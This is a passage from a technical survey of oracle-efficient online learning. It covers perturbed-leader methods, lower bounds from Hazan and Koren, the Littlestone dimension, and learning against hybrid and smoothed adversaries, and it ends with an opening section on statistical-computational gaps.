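where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the initial amount of noise. The estimates vary most in directions where the learner's actions differ little, so the noise grows fastest there. The AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed this form of noise, according to Wei.

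The learner calls the optimiser many times in each round, because it must simulate its own choices to calculate the estimate. The number of simulations per round grows as $\sqrt T$, so the total running time grows as $T^{3/2}$. It is still unknown whether an oracle-efficient learner can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret for general action sets in time proportional to $T$.

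## How much does an optimisation oracle help against an adversary?

Follow the perturbed leader can learn using an optimisation oracle when the noise fits the structure of the class, as it does for routes that share streets. Hazan and Koren showed that when the $N$ experts have no such structure, an oracle reduces the total computation from about $N$ steps to about $\sqrt N$, and that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

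### From $N$ steps to $\sqrt N$

Their learner isn't given the losses in advance. It can call the optimisation oracle on any weighted list of outcomes. It can also call a *value oracle*, which returns the loss of one expert on one outcome. Each call counts as one step, but writing out a long list takes more steps. The aim is to bring the average regret per round below some level $\epsilon$ in as few steps as possible across all rounds.

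The algorithm relies on the experts that have led at some point, meaning they had the smallest total loss up to then. If only $L$ different experts ever lead, a version of exponential weights that considers only recent leaders has regret of about $\sqrt{LT}$, however often the lead changes. Following the current leader, by contrast, can go wrong at every change. The oracle finds each new leader in one call. To save time, the learner updates the weight of only one random candidate per round and multiplies that candidate's loss by the number of candidates to compensate.

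There may be far more than $\sqrt N$ leaders, so the learner also draws slightly more than $\sqrt N$ experts at random before the first round. If all experts are ranked by the last round in which they lead, latest first, the sample very probably includes one of the top $\sqrt N$, say expert $g$. When $g$ leads for the last time, it has the smallest total loss so far, so up to then the learner only has to compete with its sample. From then on, at most $\sqrt N$ different experts lead, and the method for few leaders works. The learner can't tell when $g$ has led for the last time, so it runs both methods and uses exponential weights to choose between them.

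The average regret is about $N^{1/4}/\sqrt T$, and each round takes logarithmic time. Reaching average regret $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$ time in total, compared with $N/\epsilon^2$ for ordinary exponential weights. For $2^{100}$ experts and a fixed accuracy, the oracle cuts about $10^{30}$ steps to about $10^{15}$.

However, the oracle method needs many more rounds. To reach an average regret of 0.1, it needs about $10^{17}$ short rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms, while exponential weights needs about 3,500 rounds of $10^{30}$ steps each. The oracle method is therefore most useful when a computer can simulate the rounds, for example by playing both sides of a game to find an equilibrium. Hazan and Koren show that $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$ steps are enough to approximately solve a two-player zero-sum game if each player has $N$ strategies and an oracle for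 the best response.

The oracle helps far more when the data are independent draws from one distribution than when an adversary chooses them. Suppose one of $2^{100}$ hypotheses is always right. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 10% of draws fits $m$ examples with probability below $0.9^m$. After 702 examples, the chance that any such hypothesis still fits is below 1%, so with probability above 99%, a single oracle call returns a hypothesis that is wrong on at most 10% of draws. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and the learner never has to search the class itself.

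### One hidden expert in each block

The lower bound uses $N = n^2$ experts, divided into $n$ blocks of $n$, and gives the experts and the outcomes the same set of numbers. The adversary secretly picks one good number at random from each block. An expert's loss is 0 if the expert and the outcome both have good numbers and the expert's number is at least as large as the outcome's. Otherwise the loss is 1. The adversary then plays the outcomes with good numbers in increasing order.

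With nine experts, the blocks are 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the good experts might be 2, 6 and 7.

| Round | Outcome | Experts that lose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Expert 7 never loses. After round 1 the learner knows that expert 2 was good, but expert 2 loses in every later round. To avoid a loss, the learner has to find a good expert before the adversary reveals it.

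The oracle doesn't help with this search. For any list of outcomes, the largest good number on the list is a best expert. If the list has no good numbers, all experts do equally badly on it. The oracle can therefore always answer with a number already on the list. To find a block's good expert, which is equally likely to be any of the $n$ experts there, the learner has to include it in a query. If the learner's queries include $m_i$ numbers from block $i$ on average, it finds that block's good expert in time with probability at most $2m_i/n$. These probabilities must add up to at least 1/2 for the learner to have a 50% chance of finding any good expert, so its queries must include at least $n/4 = \sqrt N/4$ numbers in total on average. A learner that finds none loses every round. For $2^{100}$ experts, $\sqrt N/4$ is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$.

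This argument limits the total size of the queries but not their number. A single call that lists every outcome in the last block would return the best expert, but the list has $\sqrt N$ entries, so writing it out takes as long as the lower bound requires.

Hazan and Koren extend the bound to yes/no classification, but only for learners that must follow one of the hypotheses in each round. An improper learner, which doesn't have to follow any hypothesis, can easily avoid mistakes in their construction because almost all the hypotheses are wrong in every round. It can pick a hypothesis at random and predict the opposite, which leads to fewer than one mistake on average in $\sqrt N$ rounds. Lower bounds for improper learners need a different construction and a better measure of a class than its size.

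### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. It determines how many independent examples a learner needs. The *Littlestone dimension* plays the same role for online learning. It is defined using complete binary trees with a point at each node, where the label of each point determines which point comes next. The dimension is the greatest depth $d$ of such a tree in which each of the $2^d$ paths agrees with some hypothesis. An adversary can move down the tree and contradict every prediction, which forces $d$ mistakes while some hypothesis still fits all the labels.

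For thresholds, the Littlestone dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. A threshold $z$ labels a number "yes" if it is at most $z$ and "no" otherwise. No threshold labels a smaller number "no" and a larger one "yes", so the VC dimension is 1. But with $2^{100}$ thresholds, the adversary can present the middle number, contradict the learner's prediction, and repeat with the half of the thresholds that still fit. It can do this 100 times, so the Littlestone dimension is 100. If the threshold can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

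The Littlestone dimension is at most $\log_2 N$, since each path needs its own hypothesis, and it can be much smaller. Suppose each of $2^{100}$ hypotheses outputs "yes" on a different point and "no" on all others. The Littlestone dimension is then 1, because a learner can predict "no" until its first mistake, which reveals the right hypothesis.

Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that $d$ mistakes are also enough in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

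### An optimal algorithm that is hard to run

Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* resembles a majority vote. For each new point, it divides the hypotheses that fit the data so far into those that label the point "yes" and those that label it "no". It then predicts the label of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension, rather than the larger group. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as their union, because the new point could then be the root of a deeper tree than that dimension allows. Each mistake therefore leaves a class of lower dimension, so the algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes.

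Computing these dimensions is intractable, even for a small class. Suppose the learner has a table of every hypothesis's label for every point. A majority vote takes one pass through the table. But Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023) report in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm computes the Littlestone dimension in time polynomial in the table's size $n$, or even in time $n^{o(\log n)}$. Approximating it to within a constant factor is also intractable.

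For some infinite classes, no program can run the algorithm. In *On Computable Online Learning*, Hasrati and Ben-David (2023) build such a class from the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program eventually stops. Each program $e$ has three points, $3e$, $3e+1$ and $3e+2$. One hypothesis labels only $3e$ "yes". If program $e$ halts when run on its own number, the class also contains a hypothesis that labels only the first two points "yes" and one that labels all three "yes".

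Suppose the learner has seen that $3e$ is labelled "yes" and must now label $3e+1$. If the program halts, two of the three remaining hypotheses label it "yes". Together those two have dimension 1, and the third alone has dimension 0, so the Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts "yes". If the program never halts, only the first hypothesis remains, and the algorithm predicts "no". A program that computed these predictions would solve the halting problem.

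This class still has a computable learner that makes at most two mistakes, which is optimal, though the learner doesn't make the best prediction after every possible history. Hasrati and Ben-David also construct a class for which no computable learner achieves the optimal mistake bound, and another, with Littlestone dimension 1, for which no computable learner has a finite mistake bound.

No program can list the hypotheses of that last class. Kozachinskiy and Steifer show that if a program can list a class's hypotheses and the class has finite Littlestone dimension, then some computable learner has a finite mistake bound. The learner goes through the list until it finds a hypothesis that fits the data, so it needs only an oracle and does not have to compute Littlestone dimensions.

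### Learning a class only through an oracle

*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such learner for general classes. The learner has access to the class only through a *consistent oracle*, which returns a hypothesis that fits the given data if one exists. In the realizable case, the learner calls the oracle once per round and makes at most $C^d$ mistakes, for some constant $C$.

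Kozachinskiy and Steifer found a simpler algorithm that makes at most about $256^d$ mistakes. After each mistake, the learner asks the oracle for a hypothesis that fits all the examples it has got wrong so far. It predicts by majority vote among some of its collected hypotheses. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the voters gave that point the wrong label, while every hypothesis the oracle returns later gives it the right one. If a group of the wrong voters and a group of later hypotheses both have dimension $k$, together they have dimension at least $k+1$. Enough mistakes would push the dimension above $d$, which is impossible.

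The exponential growth is unavoidable, and a weaker version of Kozachinskiy and Steifer's lower bound has a short proof. The adversary picks any $2^{d+1}-1$ points and contradicts the learner's prediction on each one. After each round, the oracle returns an arbitrary function that fits the labels so far. The learner therefore sees at most $2^{d+1}-1$ functions. Shattering a tree of depth $d+1$ takes $2^{d+1}$ functions, so these could all belong to a class of Littlestone dimension $d$. The full version raises the bound to $3^d$. With $d = 10$, that is 59,049 mistakes, compared with 10 for the Standard Optimal Algorithm. The upper bound is $256^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$, so it is still unclear how many mistakes the best such learner would make.

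These lower bounds apply to deterministic learners that call the oracle only on past data. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) proves a lower bound that also covers randomised learners and invented data, such as the synthetic examples used in Dudík and colleagues' method for auctions. Some classes force a randomised learner to make on the order of $2^d$ mistakes, even if it can call a full optimisation oracle on any data, any finite number of times.

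In their construction, the adversary draws secret random numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1. Each point is a list of numbers. The point in round $t$ begins with $z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$, followed by a number other than $z_t$. Each hypothesis gives the same label to all points of this form for a given $t$. The learner discovers each secret number only when a point reveals it, because it has no chance of guessing a random real number in finitely many attempts. Its earlier queries therefore cannot have included a point with the right beginning, so each new label is like a coin flip to the learner. The hypotheses are thresholds over $2^d$ such groups of points, so a learner that knew the class would make at most $d$ mistakes.

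In the agnostic case, Attias and colleagues show that regret can be at least of order $\sqrt{2^d\,T}$. These bounds assume that the learner doesn't know the points in advance. If it knows them all, it can use the oracle to find every labelling of them that the class allows, then predict as well as if it had known the class from the start.

### Pruning impossible labellings

Assos and colleagues also have an agnostic learner, but it needs about $T^{2^{O(d)}}$ oracle calls. It uses a 2009 reduction by Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. A base learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes in the realizable case would disagree with the best hypothesis in at most $M$ rounds if it received that hypothesis's labels instead of the real ones. The reduction creates an expert for every possible set of up to $M$ rounds. Each expert runs a copy of the base learner, reverses the copy's predictions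 in those rounds, and feeds the resulting predictions back to it as the true labels. One of these experts makes the same predictions as the best hypothesis, so exponential weights over all of them has small regret. But there are about $T^M$ experts, and $M$ is exponential in $d$ when the base learner can access the class only through an oracle.

Most of these experts produce labels that no hypothesis in the class could give. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, remove them as they arise. Their algorithm stores possible sequences of labels for the points so far. In each round it extends every sequence with a "yes" and with a "no", then asks an oracle, which only has to answer yes or no, whether any hypothesis fits each extended sequence. The algorithm deletes sequences that no hypothesis fits and those on which the base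 learner has made more than $M$ mistakes.

By a result known as Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ can label $t$ points in at most about $t^v$ ways, so the algorithm makes about $T^{v+1}$ calls in total. To keep the regret guarantee, it multiplies each sequence's exponential weight by the number of original experts that could still extend it. If the base learner has made $k$ mistakes on the sequence so far, that number is

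$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-k}\binom{T-t}{j}.$$

The regret is of order $\sqrt{TM\log T}$, as in the original reduction.

For $2^{100}$ thresholds and 10,000 rounds, binary search can serve as the base learner, with $M = 100$. The original reduction has about $10^{242}$ experts. But thresholds can label $t$ points in only $t+1$ ways, so the pruned version never stores more than 10,001 sequences and makes about $10^8$ oracle calls. Its regret bound is about 1,670, compared with 589 for exponential weights over the thresholds themselves. In this example, the learner could also get the 589 bound with little computation. It would group thresholds that agree on all the points so far and weight each group by its size, which a yes/no oracle can't supply.

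Pruning helps much less when the VC dimension is higher. With a VC dimension of 10 and the same number of rounds, the bound on the number of calls is about $5 \times 10^{36}$, which is larger than a class of $2^{100}$ hypotheses. The learner can make fewer calls if higher regret is acceptable. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, about $T^{1+cv}$ calls are enough for regret that grows like $T^{1-c/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

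Attias and colleagues also prove that a learner that makes very few oracle calls can have high regret, even when both dimensions are 1. In their example, the points fall into infinitely many blocks, and each hypothesis says "yes" to one block and "no" to the rest. The adversary takes new points from two hidden blocks, one labelled "yes" and the other "no", and switches to two new blocks whenever the learner calls the oracle. Without a call, the learner can't tell which of the two blocks a new point belongs to, so it is wrong half the time.

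With $Q$ calls there are at most $Q+1$ phases. The best hypothesis says "yes" to the "yes" block of one phase, and so gets at least a $1/(Q+1)$ share of the "yes" points right, as well as all of the "no" points. About half of all points are "yes", which gives

$$\text{expected regret} \ge \frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac Q2.$$

When $Q$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this lower bound is of order $T/Q$. Over a million rounds, a learner with 100 oracle calls has regret of at least 4,900. With 1,000 calls, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The gap between this bound and the $T^{v+1}$ calls of the pruning algorithm is wide, and Attias and colleagues expect that closing it will take fundamentally new ideas.

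Unlike Hazan and Koren's bound, this one counts only oracle calls, not other computation. A call that lists a billion examples still counts as one call.

### A class that is hard even for a learner that knows it

A learner that knows the definition of the class might avoid all of these lower bounds. But *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (Blum, 1990) shows that if one-way functions exist, there is a class that a polynomial-time learner can learn from independent data but not online, even if it knows the definition.

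*A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020) explains the construction. The class uses exponentially long sequences of strings, and each string has a yes/no label. From any string it is easy to compute the later strings and their labels, but hard to recover an earlier string or predict its label. With independent data, the learner stores the earliest string it has seen and computes forwards from there. After 999 examples, the chance that the next string comes before all of them is at most 1 in 1,000, so the learner is rarely wrong.

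An online adversary can present the strings in reverse order. Each new string is then earlier in the sequence than any the learner has seen, and a polynomial-time learner can do little better than guess its label. The sequence is too long for the adversary to run out of strings in polynomial time. The difficulty is purely computational. Blum notes that for yes/no inputs of a fixed length, a learner with unlimited time can learn the same classes in both settings.

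Encryption can make even thresholds hard to learn online. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) discusses a version of the problem in which the learner sees encrypted numbers and can tell only which of two is larger. With independent data, the learner can place the threshold between the largest "yes" and the smallest "no". But online learning by binary search also requires knowing whether a new number is above or below the middle of the remaining range, which the learner can't tell from the order alone. The paper therefore considers encryption that also leaks some information about the distances between numbers, which makes efficient online learning possible.

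The oracle bounds and the cryptographic ones rule out different learners. Hazan and Koren's $\sqrt N$ bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that get all their information about the losses from the two oracles. A learner that can also use the structure of the class can sometimes do much better. Blum's result covers every polynomial-time learner, including improper ones that know exactly how the class works. However, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which is false if P equals NP. It also concerns a class designed to be hard, so it doesn't show that any class people want to learn in practice is hard in the same way.

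## Which restrictions on the data make oracle methods efficient?

The hard examples in the previous section depend on an adversary that chooses which points appear and in what order. If the labeled points are instead drawn independently from one distribution, a single oracle call is enough. In intermediate settings, an adversary still chooses the labels but has less control over the points. An oracle-efficient learner can then have regret that depends on the VC dimension $v$ instead of the Littlestone dimension, often with one or two oracle calls per round.

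### Points that the learner knows in advance

In *transductive* learning, the learner receives all the points before the first round, but not their labels. A bank, for example, may know which loans come up for renewal next year and in what order, but not which borrowers will repay. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ allows at most about $T^v$ labellings of these $T$ points. Exponential weights over the labellings has regret of order $\sqrt{vT\ln T}$, but it needs a separate weight for each labelling.

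The method in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) avoids listing the labellings. In each round, the learner labels every future point by a coin flip and adds two copies of each resulting example to the real past examples. It then calls the optimisation oracle twice, once with the current point labelled "no" and once with it labelled "yes", to find the fewest mistakes any hypothesis makes in each case. If one label gives one fewer mistake than the other, the learner predicts that label. If the counts are equal, it guesses.

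Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds, which label every number up to some limit "yes". The current point is 2, the only future point is 3, and there are no past points. If the coin labels 3 "yes", any threshold that fits this label also labels 2 "yes", so the learner predicts "yes". If the coin labels 3 "no", 2 can have either label, so the learner guesses. Overall, it predicts "yes" with probability $3/4$.

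To see why this works, write "yes" and "no" as $+1$ and $-1$, let $L_t(h)$ be the number of mistakes that $h$ has made by round $t$, and let each $\epsilon_s$ be a random sign. The proof tracks the quantity

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\max_h\Big[\sum_{s>t}\epsilon_s h(x_s) - L_t(h)\Big].$$

Haghtalab and colleagues show that the learner's expected loss in round $t$ is at most $R_{t-1}-R_t$, whatever label the adversary picks. Summed over all rounds, the loss is at most $R_0 - R_T$. No future points remain after round $T$, so $-R_T$ is the best hypothesis's loss and the regret is at most $R_0$. Since there are no past labels at the start, $R_0$ measures how well the class can fit pure noise, which is of order $\sqrt{vT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

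The learner can also work with less information. If it has $K$ candidates for each round's point, one of which is correct, it can give them all random labels and achieve regret of order $\sqrt{vTK}$. If it knows the set of $T$ points but not their order, a different method achieves regret of order $v^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ with one oracle call per round.

### Independent points with adversarial labels

In *hybrid* learning, each point is an independent draw from one distribution, but an adversary chooses its label after seeing the point and everything that has happened so far. For example, loan applicants may resemble random draws from a population, while their chances of repaying depend on an economy that follows no fixed pattern. Alessandro Lazaric and Rémi Munos introduced this setting in 2009 and showed that regret of order $\sqrt{vT\ln T}$ is possible, but their method was inefficient.

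A learner that can draw extra points from the distribution can make up future points as before. *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2024) gave the first oracle-efficient method that needs no extra draws. The method divides the rounds into epochs and takes its made-up future points from earlier epochs. The usual proof fails here because it requires the made-up points to have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. If the distribution is continuous, new points almost never coincide with old ones, and the adversary also knows the old ones. The method's regret is at most of order $\sqrt v\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, with two oracle calls per round for yes/no labels. The bound improves to about $\sqrt T$ if each label depends only on the current point.

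Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, achieved $\sqrt T$ regret by restricting the labels instead. In each round, before seeing the point, the adversary picks a labelling rule from a class the learner knows. The learner sees the whole rule afterwards, so it can test every hypothesis against that rule on all past points. The regret is of order $\sqrt{vT} + \sqrt{v^*T}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $v^*$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions marking where each hypothesis disagrees with each rule. If the adversary can use any rule, $v^*$ can be infinite, which makes the bound useless. The method makes about $T^2$ oracle calls in total.

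Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, removed both limitations with a simple form of follow the perturbed leader. The learner attaches noise to the points it has already seen. Let $h(X_s)$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let $\ell_s$ be the loss in round $s$. In round $t$, the learner draws a fresh standard Gaussian number $G_{t,s}$ for each earlier round $s$ and follows the hypothesis that minimises

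$$\sum_{s<t}\ell_s(h(X_s)) - c\sum_{s<t}G_{t,s}\,h(X_s), \qquad c = 4\sqrt{\ln T}.$$

Each past point thus carries a random bonus or penalty for answering "yes". The oracle can treat these as weights on ordinary examples, so one call per round is enough. The expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}\,(\ln T)^2$ for $N$ hypotheses and, up to logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{vT}$ for an infinite class.

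This bound nearly matches the growth rate of exponential weights, but its logarithmic factors can make it large in practice. With $2^{100}$ hypotheses, it exceeds $T$ for about the first 3.6 million rounds, even if its unstated constant is 1.

### Disagreement among the near-leaders

Buzaglo and Hazan's proof concerns the hypotheses whose noisy totals are within a small amount $r$ of the leader's. If all these near-leaders agree at the new point, a single round's loss and noise are unlikely to change the learner's prediction there. The learner is unstable only at points where near-leaders disagree, so its regret depends on how often new points fall in this *disagreement region*.

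The noise keeps the region small on past points. If near-leaders disagree at a past point, the bonus at that point can decide the leader's answer there. The leader's answers are then correlated with the noise, and the best of $N$ hypotheses can match $n$ random numbers only to a limited extent. The expected number of past points in the region is at most

$$2\sqrt{n\,e^{r^2/c^2}\ln N}.$$

With $2^{100}$ hypotheses, a million past points and $r=1$, this is about 16,700 points, or 1.7% of them.

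The share may differ for new points, because the adversary chose the past labels after seeing the past points, so the region depends on those points. Buzaglo and Hazan look at past points where the near-leaders agree even though the noise strongly favours the opposite answer. They can reconstruct the set of near-leaders without knowing where these points are, so the points act as a fresh sample. None of them falls in the disagreement region, which would be very unlikely if the region were large.

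A new point therefore falls in the region with probability of order $\sqrt{(\ln N)/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Summing over $n = 1, \dots, T$ gives the $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ rate.

The method also works when the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. The learner tries random actions in some rounds and learns only from those rounds. With $K$ actions, its regret is of order $K^{2/3}T^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the regret of Wu and colleagues' method grows as $T^{4/5}$.

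### Smoothed points

Independence rules out trends and feedback. *Smoothed* online learning allows both, but limits how much probability the adversary can put on points that are rare under a fixed *base distribution* $\mu$. The adversary chooses each point's distribution, which may depend on the learner's earlier predictions but must have density at most $1/\sigma$ relative to $\mu$. With $\sigma = 1$, every point is an independent draw from $\mu$, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary becomes almost unrestricted.

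The density limit weakens the binary search that makes thresholds hard to learn. If $\mu$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.01$, the adversary can confine the next point to an interval of length 0.01 but no shorter. After 14 halvings, the remaining interval has length 0.00006, and the next point falls in it with probability at most 0.6%.

Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give a short proof that a smoothed adversary is close to one that picks from a random list. The proof uses a *coupling*, which generates the adversary's points from independent draws. In each round, the coupling draws $k$ points from $\mu$ and accepts each point $z$ with probability $\sigma\,p_t(z)/\mu(z)$, where $p_t$ is the adversary's distribution. The density limit keeps this probability at most 1. An accepted point has distribution $p_t$, so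 a random choice among the accepted points is a valid move for the adversary.

Each draw is accepted with probability $\sigma$, so all $k$ draws in a round fail with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. For $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, $k = 1{,}375$ keeps the chance that any round fails below 1%. If no round fails, the adversary's 10,000 points all lie among about 14 million independent draws, however the adversary reacts to the learner.

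The logarithm of the number of ways to label these $kT$ draws grows only with $\ln(T/\sigma)$. Block and colleagues report that regret of order $\sqrt{vT\ln(T/\sigma)}$ is possible. The method runs exponential weights over a finite set of representative hypotheses, chosen so that every other hypothesis almost always agrees with at least one of them. The number of representatives grows exponentially with $v$.

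Oracle methods can again use made-up examples if the learner can draw points from $\mu$. Inventing about $(\ln T)/\sigma$ candidates for each future round gives regret of order $\sqrt{vT/\sigma}$. For yes/no labels, Haghtalab and colleagues have a better method with one oracle call per round. The learner adds a random number of points from $\mu$ with random labels, $n$ on average, then follows the best hypothesis. The number of made-up examples has a Poisson distribution, which makes the counts at different points independent. Because the adversary can't aim precisely, one real example is then hard to detect among the made-up ones, and the learner's choice of hypothesis is stable. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

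$$\sqrt{vn} + T\sqrt{\frac{v}{n\sigma}}.$$

The first term comes from the noise and the second from instability. Setting $n = T/\sqrt\sigma$ balances them and gives $\sqrt{vT/\sqrt\sigma}$.

The oracle only has to process data from the adversary's distributions and from $\mu$, so an optimiser that works well on typical data may be good enough, even if the optimisation problem is intractable in the worst case.

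### The computational gap for smoothed data

For $v = 10$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, the bounds are as follows.

| $\sigma$ | Exponential weights, $\sqrt{vT\ln(1/\sigma)}$ | Oracle method, $\sqrt{vT/\sqrt\sigma}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 9,600 | 31,600 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 26,300 | $10^{11}$ |

The second oracle bound is useless, since the learner can't lose more than a million. Block et al. and Haghtalab et al. both adapt Hazan and Koren's lower bound to show that some such gap is unavoidable for *proper* learners, which must choose a hypothesis from the class before seeing the point. If there are $1/\sigma$ possible points and $\mu$ is uniform, every distribution satisfies the density limit, so the smoothed adversary is as powerful as an unrestricted one.

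Block and colleagues prove that a proper learner with an oracle needs total time of about $1/\sqrt\sigma$, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee regret below $T/200$. For $\sigma = 2^{-100}$, that is about $10^{15}$ steps. A learner whose total running time is $T^2$ would need about 33 million rounds, whereas exponential weights needs a number of rounds that grows only with $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that a proper learner whose total running time is much less than $\sqrt{v/\sigma}$ can have regret of order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{v/\sigma}}$, or of order $T$ if that is smaller. This grows with $1/\sigma$ at the same rate as their algorithm's regret. They also prove that no choice of $n$ improves their algorithm's bound by more than logarithmic factors. Learners that invent future data are improper, but Block and colleagues show that a polynomial dependence on $1/\sigma$ is inherent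 to that method too. It is still unknown whether some other improper learner could do much better.

### An unknown base distribution

Block and colleagues prove that if the learner neither knows $\mu$ nor can sample from it, regret can be at least $T/2$ as long as $T \le 1/\sigma$, no matter how much computation the learner uses. For example, the adversary can fix $T$ random labels in advance and choose the points that a binary search with those labels would visit. If $\mu$ is uniform over these $T$ points, the sequence is smoothed with $\sigma = 1/T$. Some threshold fits every label, but the learner can only guess each one and is wrong half the time on average.

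Polynomial dependence on $1/\sigma$ is therefore necessary when $\mu$ is unknown. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) gave the first algorithm with sublinear regret for arbitrary labels in this setting, but it was not oracle-efficient. Following the leader without noise works if some hypothesis fits all the labels, but it can fail when the labels are arbitrary.

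In October 2026, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, proved that Gaussian noise on past points works here too. Their learner is almost the same as Buzaglo and Hazan's, but the scale of its noise is fixed. It doesn't need to know $\mu$, $\sigma$ or $T$, and it makes one oracle call per round. For a class of VC dimension $v$, its expected regret is at most a constant times

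$$v\,\big(\ln(2T/\sigma)\big)^2\sqrt{T/\sigma}.$$

The labels can be arbitrary, but the density limit must hold in every round for the same fixed $\mu$. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is $\sqrt v$ times the best possible. With $v = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the bound falls below $T$ only after about six billion rounds, even ignoring the constant. According to Voitovych and colleagues, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed the switch to Gaussian noise, which improved on a $T^{3/4}$ bound they had found with an earlier model.

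Buzaglo and Hazan's proof doesn't extend directly to this setting because it relies on independent points. Voitovych and colleagues instead compare the learner with exponential weights over a finite set of representative hypotheses. Nobody has to run this second algorithm, since it appears only in the proof. Let $S_h$ be hypothesis $h$'s noisy score on the past data. The perturbed leader has score $\max_h S_h$, while exponential weights depends on $\ln\sum_h e^{S_h}$, the logarithm of the normalising sum. For $M$ hypotheses,

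$$\max_h S_h \;\le\; \ln\sum_h e^{S_h} \;\le\; \max_h S_h + \ln M.$$

Each algorithm's prediction at a past point is the rate at which its quantity changes with the noise at that point. The two quantities are always close, so their average rates of change under Gaussian noise are close too, and the algorithms' average predictions nearly agree on past points. The density limit extends this agreement to most new points because it prevents the adversary from repeatedly finding regions that past points missed. Exponential weights has low regret in this setting, so the perturbed leader does too.

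Learning is possible under weaker restrictions than a density limit. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, show that limiting the probability of regions where two hypotheses disagree is enough to learn a class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its distributions in advance. For linear classifiers, they give a learner that succeeds under every restriction that makes learning possible, without knowing which one applies. Their procedures can be efficient for linear classifiers but are not efficient in general.

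### What the assumptions exclude

The table lists the best oracle-efficient bounds above for yes/no labels, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about the points | Regret | Oracle calls per round | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance, in order | $\sqrt{vT}$ | 2 | Unforeseen points |
| Known in advance, order unknown | $v^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 1 | Unforeseen points |
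| Independent, labels from a known class | $\sqrt{vT}+\sqrt{v^*T}$ | About $T$ | Trends in the points, unfamiliar labelling rules |
| Independent, any labels | $\sqrt{vT}$ | 1 | Trends in the points |
| Smoothed, known $\mu$ | $\sqrt{vT/\sqrt\sigma}$ | 1 | Precise aim at points that are rare under $\mu$ |
| Smoothed, unknown $\mu$ | $v\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ | 1 | Precise aim at many different points |

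Most importantly, these restrictions limit how the environment can react to the learner's predictions, as spammers do when they rewrite messages that a filter blocks. The labels may react in all these settings, but if the points are independent, tomorrow's messages can't depend on what the filter blocked today. Smoothed points can react, so spammers may shift towards messages that the filter tends to miss, but they can't always find the exact message that it will get wrong.

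The limit is severe when the environment chooses exact points in response to the learner's predictions. Suppose it chooses points by binary search and contradicts every prediction for 20 rounds. Depending on the predictions, it may present any of about a million points. The base distribution is fixed in advance and must give each of these points a probability of at least $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is at most about one in a million. The bound for an unknown $\mu$ is then above 4,500, even without its constant and logarithmic factors, although the learner can make at most 20 mistakes.

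Low regret is also less meaningful when the data depend on the learner's earlier predictions. Regret compares a spam filter with other filters on the messages that actually arrived, but the spammers would have written different messages for a different filter.

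## When do the data suffice but the computation does not?

A problem has a *statistical-computational gap* when the data are sufficient for good predictions but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that makes them. In these problems, the data come from the same prior that the learner uses, so the posterior is exactly right. A Bayesian therefore can't object that such data are very unlikely under any reasonable prior, as they could for most of the earlier hard cases, which need an opponent to pick the formula in the clause game or hide the good experts. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) lists many problems that appear to have such gaps, including detecting communities in networks and separating mixtures of Gaussian distributions.

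### Planted clique

In the *planted clique* problem, a fair coin flip for each pair among $n$ people decides whether those two are friends. Then $k$ people are picked at random and all made friends with one another. The task is to find this group, or at least to tell the network from one without a planted group.

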